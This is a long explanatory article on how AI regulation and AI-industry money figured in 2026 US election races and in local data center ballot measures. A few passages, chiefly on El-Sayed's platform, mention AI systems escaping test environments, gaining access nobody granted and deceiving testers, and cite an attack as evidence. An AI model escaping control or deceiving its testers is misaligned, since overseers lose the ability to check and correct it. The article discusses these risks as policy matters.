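AI became a more urgent subject in September, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, caused widespread alarm about the risks that AI companies were taking. According to Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*, campaign workers who had answered general questions about AI a few months earlier now had to prepare for different conversations with voters. In October the two candidates argued on stage about a local newsroom's AI coverage. In the view of Stoll (2026), in *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates*, the facts got lost in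 that exchange.

### Public First's money and the chatbot

Public First was already supporting Wiener in June, when The Information noted that the rival AI super PACs were opposing each other only in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future had little reason to enter the San Francisco race, because it disliked the law Wiener had written and also opposed the data center moratorium Chan wanted.

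Public First had spent $500,000 on the race by August, according to Gazetteer SF, and in October it gave $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener. Some reports describe the money as a contribution to Wiener's campaign, which would have been illegal at that size.

Chan said that politicians should not be able to claim they support AI regulation "while being bankrolled by Big Tech billionaires". In August, Wiener's campaign launched ConnieChan.ai, a parody chatbot that portrayed her as opposed to housing, transit and much else, and a representative for Chan told Gazetteer SF that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI". The left-leaning local site 48 Hills reported in *Wiener's racist, sexist Anthropic AI chatbot attacks Chan* (2026) that the campaign had built the chatbot with Anthropic's Claude.

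The short-lived chatbot produced a line about Chan's "San Francisco accent", and Pelosi and six other elected officials who supported Chan denounced it as racist and sexist. Wiener's campaign replied that a couple of users had submitted 109 questions about her accent, race, gender, appearance or citizenship to provoke such an answer. Axios observed in *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026) that the campaign had still attributed words to an opponent using a system whose answers it could not control.

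After the election, Wiener rejected the criticism of Public First's money. He attributed the network's support to his record, saying that no American lawmaker before him had written an AI regulation bill and got it passed. That claim is too broad, since Colorado passed its law on algorithmic discrimination a year before SB 53, but he did write the first state law on frontier AI safety.

His explanation and Chan's suspicion could both be true, because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. But the terms of the company's own gifts barred their use for election spending, and Wiener's program would restrict Anthropic much more than SB 53 does. The program would let courts stop a company's AI development if the company repeatedly and willfully violated safety standards.

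### Why the result was not a vote for regulation over no regulation

KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* reported in October that Wiener and Chan agreed that the government must regulate AI but disagreed about how. Voters who wanted AI left alone therefore had no candidate to choose. The losing candidate wanted the stricter policy on data centers.

The endorsements did not divide along those lines either. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 and then backed Chan, who wanted to halt data center construction. Representative Ro Khanna also endorsed Chan, although Wiener later cited Khanna's legislation as an example of the regulator he wanted. Khanna had also announced a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026).

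Voters also had other reasons to prefer one candidate, such as Wiener's long record on housing or Chan's labor support. Wiener's victory shows that a candidate can write a frontier AI law and still win, but Leading the Future did not campaign against him the way it had against Bores.

### Wiener's program for Congress

Wiener set out his priorities in an interview with MIT Technology Review, *Nancy Pelosi's replacement is ready to regulate AI*, hours after he was declared the winner. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), he wants a strong federal regulator, testing and audits of AI models, whistleblower protections, and a requirement that developers build in a kill switch. SB 1047 had included testing, audits and a way to shut models down, so his plan would restore much of what SB 53 left out.

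Wiener also wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes meaningfully to making better AI. The day before the interview, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR published a report that many readers took as evidence that Anthropic had reached this point. Wiener called the report "very concerning" and warned that society could "sleepwalk into a disaster".

Wiener opposes broad preemption because he sees states as laboratories for policy, but he does not object to national rules. When he introduced SB 1047, he said he would love a single federal law that dealt effectively with AI safety, and in February 2026 he suggested SB 53 as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

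By December, Wiener's demands went well beyond SB 53. At an Axios event on December 3, he called for "very strong action" within the new Congress's first 100 days. He wanted to block recursive self-improvement until strong guardrails exist, and perhaps permanently. He also proposed capping the computing power companies use for AI research, development and training, which would leave more for consumer products and safety research.

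### The limits of a first term

Wiener will have much less power in Washington than he had in Sacramento. Around the time he introduced SB 1047, he became chair of the state Senate's budget committee. KQED wrote that this arguably made him the legislator best placed to pass an ambitious AI bill. In the House, he will be one of at least 260 Democrats. Party leaders and committee chairs largely decide which bills get a hearing and a vote, and chairs are usually long-serving members. A newcomer can introduce bills and propose amendments, but needs support from leaders and chairs to advance them.

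Wiener's experience may give him more influence than most new members of Congress, but it does not guarantee him any power over AI policy, as Pho (2026) pointed out in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*. Wiener described himself as only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress would act, because of its poor record on regulating technology and the difficulty of getting a bill past Trump.

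Wiener plans to seek a seat on a select committee on AI if House Democrats create one. The committee would give him a public platform, but select committees can usually only investigate and recommend, while standing committees write the bills.

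## Colorado and Utah: other authors of state AI bills

Alex Bores and Scott Wiener ran for safe Democratic seats, while Manny Rutinel ran for a seat held by a Republican. Rutinel sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law and won the state's 8th district, north of Denver, with support from some of Bores's donors. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and was the only one of these four legislators to lose in the primaries.

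### Rutinel's victory over Gabe Evans

Rutinel beat the incumbent, Gabe Evans, by 55.5 percent to 40.6 percent. A Yale Law School graduate and former economist for the US Army Corps of Engineers, he emphasized that he came from a working-class family and that his mother, a Latin American immigrant, was a single parent. Evans, an Army veteran and former police officer, had served one term, according to Associated Press' *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House* (2026).

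In June, CBS News' *Progressive Manny Rutinel projected to win the Democratic primary* (2026) called the seat one of a handful of toss-ups in the country. By late October, three independent raters gave Rutinel a slight advantage, although a September poll for a conservative group that supported Evans had put him two points ahead.

The 15-point margin was much larger than those ratings suggested, but Rutinel's record on AI probably explains little of it. Democrats won about 60 percent of the statewide House vote in Colorado and took three seats from Republicans, who kept only one of the state's eight.

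### Rutinel's part in the Colorado AI Act

Rutinel was one of the law's main authors, according to the legislature's records. He and Brianna Titone were its lead sponsors in the state House, and Robert Rodriguez led the effort in the Senate. Rutinel and Titone presented the bill to a House committee on the evening of May 4, 2024, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). Rutinel explained one of the two amendments the committee adopted. He also moved to send the bill to the full House, and the committee approved the motion 7 to 4.

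Only one of the 17 witnesses that evening supported the bill as it stood. Four opposed it, including representatives of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a labor federation, and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. Eleven wanted changes, including the state's bankers, the governor's technology office and the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group. The state's Department of Law was neutral. The House passed the bill 41 to 22 four days later, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17.

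### What the law required

The Colorado AI Act dealt with AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether to hire someone. It focused on algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when the use of an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race or sex.

Developers of these systems, and the companies that used them, would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. The law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed a list of steps, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An employer that used AI to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to:

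- run a risk management program and assess the system's impact
- check every year that the system was not discriminating
- tell applicants that AI was a substantial factor in the decision
- let applicants correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, appeal a rejection to a person
- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days

Colorado's law covered a large number of companies, including many that had never built an AI model, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a few frontier developers. But the Colorado law did not require developers to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

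Rutinel's 2025 bill to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI companies was closer to the frontier laws, but it did not pass. California included similar protections in SB 53 that year.

### The repeal

Colorado's law never took effect. It was due to start in February 2026, but lawmakers moved the date to June 30. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and the Trump administration also opposed it. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that Attorney General Phil Weiser had also confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer while a replacement was pending.

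Polis signed the replacement on May 14, about six weeks before the original would have taken effect. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Companies must still give notice and keep records when automated tools materially influence important decisions, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

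| | Colorado AI Act (2024) | Colorado's replacement (2026) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users of AI that makes important decisions about people | Developers and users of automated tools that materially influence such decisions | Developers of frontier models |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Give notice, keep records and respect consumer rights | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
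| Status | Repealed before it took effect | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | In force since January 2026 |

Rutinel was also a House sponsor of the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), although other legislators led the bill. He therefore ran for Congress as a sponsor of both the stricter law and the milder one. Governors also rejected Bores's and Wiener's strictest proposals, but New York and California kept laws on the same subject as the original bills, while Colorado dropped the central duty in its law.

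Business groups then asked for more time to comply with the milder version. Weiser's office published draft rules on October 6 and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this statement would not bind the attorney general later. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could also delay the new law.

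### AI money for Rutinel

The best-known AI-related spending in the district was about $600,000 that the Public First network spent against Evans. That was small for a race in which Rutinel had raised $9.5 million by mid-October.

AI groups spent much more on the June 30 Democratic primary, in which Rutinel faced Shannon Bird, another state legislator. Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, which had also supported Bores, spent $977,000 to support Rutinel. As White pointed out, the industry's other AI super PACs probably did not see Rutinel's victory as their own, because they disagree with his supporters about regulation.

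Rutinel had also received more than $250,000 from employees of AI companies, including over $160,000 from those at Anthropic. He may have appealed to these donors partly because of his ties to AI safety advocates and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He had long worked on animal welfare, another of the movement's main causes, and in January a post on its online forum recommended him because of that work.

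### The $2 million that went through Latino Victory Fund

The largest known sum from an AI group reached the race through Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that supports Latino candidates. The day after the primary, Veronica Irwin revealed in Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* that Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, had given the fund $2 million. The fund had endorsed Rutinel in October 2025, but its ads for him did not air until June 9 and June 16. It spent $1 million supporting him and $1 million opposing Bird.

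The arrangement was legal. Before the vote, Latino Victory Fund disclosed what it spent on the ads, but it did not have to name Public First Action as a donor until a report due later in July. Anyone who looked up the ads then would have found only Latino Victory Fund's name. Voters could learn of Public First's role from July 1, after Bird had lost the primary and four months before the general election.

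Even the July report would not identify the original donors, because Public First Action does not have to name them. Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in federal elections, so if the nonprofit respected that condition, the $2 million came from someone else.

A Public First spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, confirmed the contributions and said he expected Latino Victory Fund to report them. He added that Public First Action "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the ads. This explains who controlled the advertising, but not why Public First kept quiet about the gift until a reporter asked. The contributions match the super PAC's reported spending on the race, which suggests that both groups understood what the money was for. Latino Victory Fund and Rutinel's campaign did not respond to Transformer.

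Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center compared the method to "pop-up" PACs, which political operatives create shortly before an election so that donors' names come out only afterward. Latino Victory Fund was an established group, but the timing had the same effect. Public First had also supported Wiener through another PAC earlier in the year, and the public learned of that support well before election day.

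Public First may have had other reasons to work through Latino Victory Fund. About 40 percent of the district's residents are Latino, and Ports noted that groups like the fund can be better at getting their supporters to vote. Public First also had a reason to be discreet. According to a New York Times report that Transformer cited, the main Democratic super PAC for House races had discouraged the largest AI groups from spending in the district.

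Latino Victory Fund's online ads focused on immigration, prescription drug costs and voting rights, and do not appear to have discussed Rutinel's position on AI. One attacked Bird for voting against a state bill to stop local authorities from cooperating with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Leading the Future had also attacked Bores over ICE in New York. Both networks therefore paid for messages about immigration in races they had entered because of AI.

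White's list of AI money in the district, published the morning after the general election, includes the $600,000 and the $977,000 but not the $2 million. Her totals for AI groups probably exclude it too, because Latino Victory Fund is not an AI group. The $2 million brings Public First's support for Rutinel to about $2.6 million, more than four times the figure in most accounts of the race.

### Did the money decide the primary?

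Rutinel won the primary 62.8 percent to 32.5 percent. Latino Victory Fund and You Can Push Back had together spent almost $3 million to help him, while Bird's campaign had raised $2.2 million by June 10. If AI money changed a result in Colorado, it was more likely the primary than the general election.

In late April, a GBAO poll for Latino Victory found Bird leading Rutinel 32 percent to 31. In GBAO's June 11 to 14 poll, Rutinel led 44 to 31. Latino Victory Fund's first ads began only two days before the second poll, so they are unlikely to explain most of his gain. Rutinel had also raised nearly twice as much as Bird, and bettors on the prediction market Kalshi had favored him since December.

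The ads may still have widened Rutinel's lead. One in five voters in the second poll were undecided, and between that poll and the vote he gained almost 19 points while Bird gained less than two. But late swings toward the front-runner are common in primaries, and the poll came from an organization that supported him.

### Doug Fiefia and Utah's transparency bill

Early in 2026, the White House pressured Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator and fellow Republican, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios described the bill as an early target of the administration's campaign against state AI regulation. The Associated Press noted in June that there had been no federal lawsuits, but this was an incomplete measure of the pressure on states, because the administration does not need to sue when a legislator withdraws a bill.

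Fiefia publicly defied the administration for months while running for the state Senate. He also criticized AI super PACs and money from "tech oligarchs". He won the Republican nomination in the June 23 primary, although Axios reported that he had "won election" to the Senate. He said he would keep working on AI in the Senate.

Fiefia's nomination shows that a Republican could resist Trump on AI regulation without losing a Republican primary, at least for a state office. On the same day, Karianne Lisonbee, a Republican state legislator in Utah, lost her challenge to Representative Blake Moore after campaigning on a related issue, his position on the proposed Stratos data center. The project, which the businessman Kevin O'Leary supports, had become controversial because of its size and demand for water. Moore did not oppose it directly. He argued that data centers matter for national security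 and that local communities should have a say over water.

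## Michigan and Los Angeles: candidates who campaigned on restricting AI

Two Michigan Democrats, Abdul El-Sayed and Will Lawrence, campaigned for tighter limits on AI than California or New York had enacted. El-Sayed won a Senate seat after calling for a ban on superintelligent AI. Lawrence unseated a Republican congressman after campaigning against data centers. In Los Angeles, Representative Jimmy Gomez lost to a more left-wing Democrat. Punchbowl News called the race an "AI proxy battle", but a misconduct inquiry probably hurt Gomez much more than the AI issue did.

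### El-Sayed's proposals before October

El-Sayed, a progressive and a physician, was already talking about AI during the Democratic primary. In June he said the public should own part of AI companies and the government should regulate them like utilities. He told Gibbons (2026, *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*) that no other industry could "cause human demise" to the same degree.

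El-Sayed's opponents in the primary, state senator Mallory McMorrow and Representative Haley Stevens, proposed guardrails without public ownership. Hashim writes in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that McMorrow's AI agenda was unusually detailed. Primary voters therefore chose El-Sayed over at least one other candidate who took AI seriously.

His June platform dealt mainly with who controls AI and who profits from it. Under it, the American people would own half the equity in frontier AI companies and receive a dividend. Most of their board members would be democratically appointed, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft would have to give up their frontier labs. He also wanted to ban certain uses of AI, such as denying medical care and firing weapons autonomously.

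By September, El-Sayed had shifted his emphasis to the danger of the technology itself. He called for a pause in AI development in response to warnings from several Anthropic researchers that AI could go rogue and wipe out humanity. He described the situation as a "break glass moment", according to the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers’ existential warning in call for AI pause*.

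### The October platform

El-Sayed released a second platform on October 13. "This is the existential crisis of our time," he said, according to a New York Times report that Hashim and Irwin quoted. He proposed permanent bans on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. El-Sayed defined it more broadly, as any AI that outthinks humans across most tasks or could escape human control. He described recursive self-improvement as AI taking control of frontier AI research. Each system could then help build a more capable successor, and progress could become too fast for people to check.

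Avachat (2026), in *AI Under Control*, set out the other main proposals on the campaign's website:

- **Pause:** Companies would stop training and releasing the most powerful systems, and construction of new AI data centers would wait too.
- **Kill switch:** Developers would have to be able to shut their systems down, and cloud and data center operators would cut off access on a lawful order.
- **Safety agency:** A Cabinet-level agency, paid for by industry fees, could inspect labs, block releases and order shutdowns.
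- **Breach reports:** Developers would have 24 hours to tell the government if a system escaped its test environment, gained access nobody had given it or deceived its testers.

The platform also included protections for whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* (2026).

The breach rule would apply to an escape even if nobody was hurt, which would close the gap in California's SB 53 that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The kill switch had support in both parties. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican whom Leading the Future had helped, was one of the sponsors of a House bill to require it.

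Much of the rest came from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Maura Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). El-Sayed said his platform went further than the bill.

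### What the bans would cover

These bans would be hard to limit to future systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the Sanders bill would prohibit.

El-Sayed would permanently ban any AI that could escape human control. He cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that models are already out of control, so his ban, taken literally, would outlaw models that already exist.

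Supporters could reply that a ban has to start early, because it may be too late to enforce one once a system can outthink people. But the permanent ban would then cover many of the same models as the temporary pause, so a model that scientists certified as safe would be free of the pause and might still be illegal under the ban.

The effect of the ban on recursive self-improvement depends just as much on wording. Anthropic may already meet Scott Wiener's looser definition, but El-Sayed's requires AI to take control of the research. A company could argue that it complies as long as its staff choose the research projects, even if its models do most of the work.

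El-Sayed also gave two different conditions for ending the pause. In one passage, it would last until real safety rules and enforcement exist and independent scientists have certified the systems as safe. In another, it would last until guardrails eliminate "all risks to human safety", a standard that no technology could meet.

### Rogers and the money behind him

El-Sayed's campaign said the Republican candidate, former congressman Mike Rogers, had dismissed concerns about AI as "fearmongering". The campaign cited a Heartland Signal article from June, so the remark came before the October platform.

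Citing The Lever, the campaign also said Rogers had up to $2.6 million invested in companies that could gain from the AI and data center boom. Candidates disclose investments in broad ranges, so the actual amount could be much lower.

Crypto and AI groups spent nearly $1.9 million to help Rogers. First Principles Digital PAC, a crypto group that White links to Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, spent $810,000 of that. Alliance for a Better Future, whose position on AI regulation is uncertain, spent the rest. White's summary of the race lists no spending by Leading the Future or Public First.

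The crypto and AI groups' spending was a small part of the Republican effort. The Senate Leadership Fund spent $47 million on the race and Elon Musk's America PAC spent $9 million, according to Gil. Together they spent about 30 times as much as those groups. El-Sayed's victory was therefore a much bigger defeat for Republican donors, including Musk, than for the AI industry's own super PACs.

### How much AI mattered in the Senate race

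AI was prominent in El-Sayed's campaign but not central to it. His website had pages for three priorities: getting money out of politics, putting money in people's pockets and Medicare for All. Gibbons reported that AI had become a topic of debate in the primary, but Bridge Michigan's debate coverage had headlines about Israel, campaign money, health care and energy prices.

Israel continued to divide the party after the primary. Stevens, who had lost to El-Sayed, endorsed Rogers just before the election. In its headline on the result, The Intercept described El-Sayed's campaign as a "Pro-Palestine Campaign".

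El-Sayed won, keeping the seat of Gary Peters, a retiring Democrat. White and Gil reported the victory but did not compare his vote with that of other Michigan Democrats. Even that comparison would be weak evidence of whether his AI platform helped him, because Stevens's endorsement of Rogers may have lost El-Sayed votes, which could hide any that the platform gained.

### Lawrence and the data centers around Lansing

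AI was much more central in Michigan's 7th district, around Lansing. Lawrence, a 36-year-old activist who had co-founded the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, opposed data centers almost from the start of his campaign in 2025. Developers then proposed several very large ones in and around Lansing. According to Sledge (2026), in *Lesson From Lansing*, data centers dominated few other races as much as this one.

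Lawrence beat two moderates in the primary, largely because of his opposition to data centers, in the view of Dayen (2026), in *MI-07*. Some Democrats worried that he was too far left for a toss-up district. In mid-September he announced a platform with three main parts:

- a moratorium on new data centers
- environmental regulations for the industry
- a national jobs program to replace work lost to AI

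In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* called this an "AI accountability platform" that also addressed fears about safety. But the three parts Sledge described concern land, water, energy and jobs. El-Sayed's October platform was mostly about what the most powerful models might do.

### Barrett's record and his answer

The incumbent, Tom Barrett, had voted for the 2025 House budget bill that included the ten-year block on state AI laws. The bill passed by a single vote, so it would have failed if he had voted no. But he did not vote on the AI clause separately, and it was a small part of a bill containing most of Trump's domestic agenda.

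The vote still gave Democrats material for advertisements. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported that in late October Tomorrow Together announced a campaign against Barrett and three other House Republicans over the vote. The group chose this issue because its polls had found voters more worried about blocking state AI rules than about data centers.

Barrett said in an August ad that Michigan's land and water belonged to Michiganders and that he had "voted against giving your tax dollars to data centers". Small print dated that vote to 2015, when he was a state legislator. The vote concerned incentives for a single data center in Grand Rapids. Dayen pointed out that Barrett had since voted for large tax breaks for data centers in the 2025 budget bill.

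Barrett's argument for local control had some merit, because a federal moratorium would also stop construction in towns that wanted the investment. But it was awkward coming from someone who had voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. He also had not flatly opposed the data center proposed for Mason, a town in the district.

*Barrett, Lawrence target data centers to bridge divides* (Roth, 2026) reports that by late October both candidates were using the issue of data centers to appeal across party lines. As in San Francisco, no leading candidate was campaigning on the industry's behalf.

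### Did the issue win the seat for Lawrence?

Lawrence declared victory early on November 4, and the Associated Press confirmed it later that day, according to Michigan Public's *Will Lawrence defeats Tom Barrett in Michigan's 7th Congressional District* (2026). Sledge attributed the win to both the national swing to Democrats and the campaign against data centers, which let Lawrence present himself as a populist when Republicans were calling him an extremist.

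Opposition to a data center in Mason could help Lawrence with some Republicans, but not all. Two Republicans outside a council meeting there both opposed the project. Emerson Hyde, a 70-year-old farmer, was voting for Lawrence, who had been to his house several times. Dan Ewart, 43, said he did not trust Lawrence, who had "said a lot of crazy stuff". Republicans were reminding voters that Lawrence had once called for defunding the police, open borders and an end to fossil fuels, according to Riccardi (2026), in *AI fears are fueling progressive Democrat's campaign in Michigan battleground district*.

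Green (2026) reported in *Progressive William Lawrence unseats Tom Barrett in Michigan* that the candidates also clashed over the war in Iran. Prices were part of the data center issue because people feared higher electricity bills. In an account of the race for *In These Times*, two leaders of Make the Road Action, whose canvassers had worked in Lansing, wrote that voters of both parties brought up rising utility bills and the loss of jobs to AI.

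A toss-up seat held by a Republican was likely to change hands in such a strong Democratic year, whatever Lawrence thought of data centers. Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, another Republican whom Tomorrow Together attacked, also lost. The reports of Lawrence's victory don't compare his vote with that of other Democrats on the ballot. Comparing it with El-Sayed's vote in the same district could not isolate the issue's effect, because El-Sayed also wanted to stop new data centers.

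The race shows that a candidate with Lawrence's past could win a closely divided district while calling for a moratorium. That matters for other Democrats deciding whether the position is too risky, even if the position was not why he won.

### Gomez and Gonzales-Torres in Los Angeles

Both finalists in California's 34th district, in Los Angeles, were Democrats. Rep. Jimmy Gomez conceded on November 4 to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a 31-year-old democratic socialist, according to MyNewsLA's *31-Year-Old Democratic Socialist Defeats Rep. Jimmy Gomez* (2026). She led by 58.7 percent to 41.3 with 73 percent of the ballots counted, according to a New York Post report carried in VoteWiser's *Democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres unseats Jimmy Gomez in LA House race*.

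In These Times brought the description of the race as an AI proxy battle to a wider audience, calling Gomez a "pro-tech Democrat". The article did not report what either candidate proposed on AI or which AI groups had taken part. It also misidentified Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the company's chief executive, so its brief account of the race is weak evidence.

White listed the district among the contests where crypto or AI super PACs had spent money, but her election summary gave no amounts for it. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group was campaigning in October against AI-backed candidates of both parties. Gomez may have been one of its targets, but this is unconfirmed.

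The better-documented division was over Israel and the direction of the Democratic Party. Gomez had funding from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, while the Democratic Socialists of America supported Gonzales-Torres (Walker, 2026, *AIPAC-Funded House Dem Loses to DSA-Backed Challenger in California*). Justice Democrats, a group that supports progressive challengers, also backed her. She promised to refuse corporate and super PAC money. Her local platform included finishing the cleanup of lead pollution from the closed Exide battery plant.

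Gomez also faced a House Ethics Committee investigation into whether he had engaged in sexual misconduct, including inappropriate contact with a House staffer. He acknowledged "personal mistakes" but said any relationship was consensual and that he had broken no House rules. CNN revealed the inquiry in June, and the committee confirmed it in August. By September, a poll showed the candidates statistically tied (Wu 2026, *California Dem faces election turbulence*).

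Gomez won about 46 percent of the vote in the six-candidate June primary, against 30.7 percent for Gonzales-Torres. In the partial November count his share was almost five points lower, even though only the two of them remained in the race. The inquiry is a more likely reason for that drop than AI. Because both candidates were Democrats, the result also cannot show whether a position on AI helped a candidate outperform the party.

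## What voters said about AI: data center ballot measures and polls

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local contests over data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. These results show what voters thought of data centers more directly than the victories of Abdul El-Sayed and Will Lawrence, who ran on whole platforms. Polls on how much AI mattered in the vote for Congress are harder to interpret. In exit polls, 56 percent of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor, but in a Republican firm's post-election poll, 1 percent named AI as what drove their vote.

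### What the 41 measures proposed

Ballotpedia, a nonprofit encyclopedia of US elections, tracked the data center ballot measures, and Bonatesta (2026) sorted them by type in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them.

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
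|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory vote for data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
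| Rezoning, permitted use or terms for a project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Rejected |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

Nine of the 41 measures were advisory and not binding. Many of the others set limits based on project size. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, will hold a vote if a project on one proposed data center site costs more than $450 million.

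Other counts differ slightly. Fortune counted 45 measures, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that opponents of data centers won all but two of 41 measures.

Most of these contests were probably not close. Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters rejected data center development, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). An earlier vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, was somewhat closer, with residents voting 2,710 to 1,371, or 66 percent to 34, to require voter approval for special tax districts worth more than $10 million, as Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* recorded in April. By mid-November, opponents of data centers had won 46 of the 47 local measures decided in 2026. Four more were on December ballots in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota, according to *Voters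 have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

These places are not a random sample of the country. More than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives, so they came from places where opponents had already organized. Some contests were one-sided. Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June through a measure that had no formal opposition, after the developer of the proposed facility had withdrawn in March, Governing reported.

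But polls show that opposition extends well beyond these towns. In a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In an October Bowling Green State University poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

### The exception in Harwood

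Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, rejected its data center measure by 325 votes to 105. The measure would have required the city to obtain an independent technical review, publish more information, hold a public hearing and justify its decision in writing before approving a large project, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. It would not have banned data centers, though headlines described the result as a vote in favor of them.

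The measure also came too late to apply to the data center that people in Harwood were arguing about. In September 2025, the city council had rezoned 320 acres for the multibillion-dollar facility, a project of the company Applied Digital. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure because it also covered other businesses and would have been expensive for such a small city. Mike Swartz, who supported it, said the speed of the project had "blindsided" residents.

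Voices of Harwood, the group behind the measure, said a campaign against it played a major role in its defeat (Minot Daily News, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026). Residents who disliked data centers could also have seen little point in a new procedure that would not affect the existing project.

### The reasons voters gave

Electricity bills come up often in accounts of the campaigns. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people mentioned utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. Voters elsewhere worried about water and land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on local grids. Residents of Monterey Park also expected air pollution. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* found similar concerns among people gathering signatures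 in several cities.

Some opponents care most about who has to live next to industry. Mahoney traces part of the movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups fought pollution from an xAI facility. They wanted a say in whether such plants were built in their neighborhoods at all.

Other objections were more about the technology industry than the buildings. At a Newsweek webinar on November 10, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said people in focus groups had called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Buchanan said that telling participants that data centers run services such as GPS and Netflix did little to win them over, because those services already worked and people saw no need for more buildings. Mills (2026) covered the webinar in *AI barely drove votes. Voters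 still wanted a crackdown*.

### Why one poll found 56 percent and another 1 percent

Three polls asked about AI's importance in different ways.

| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit poll | Election day | How much AI data centers mattered in the vote for Congress | 56% "crucial" or "major" |
| NBC News | October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centers |
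| Cygnal | After the election | What drove the vote | 1% named AI |

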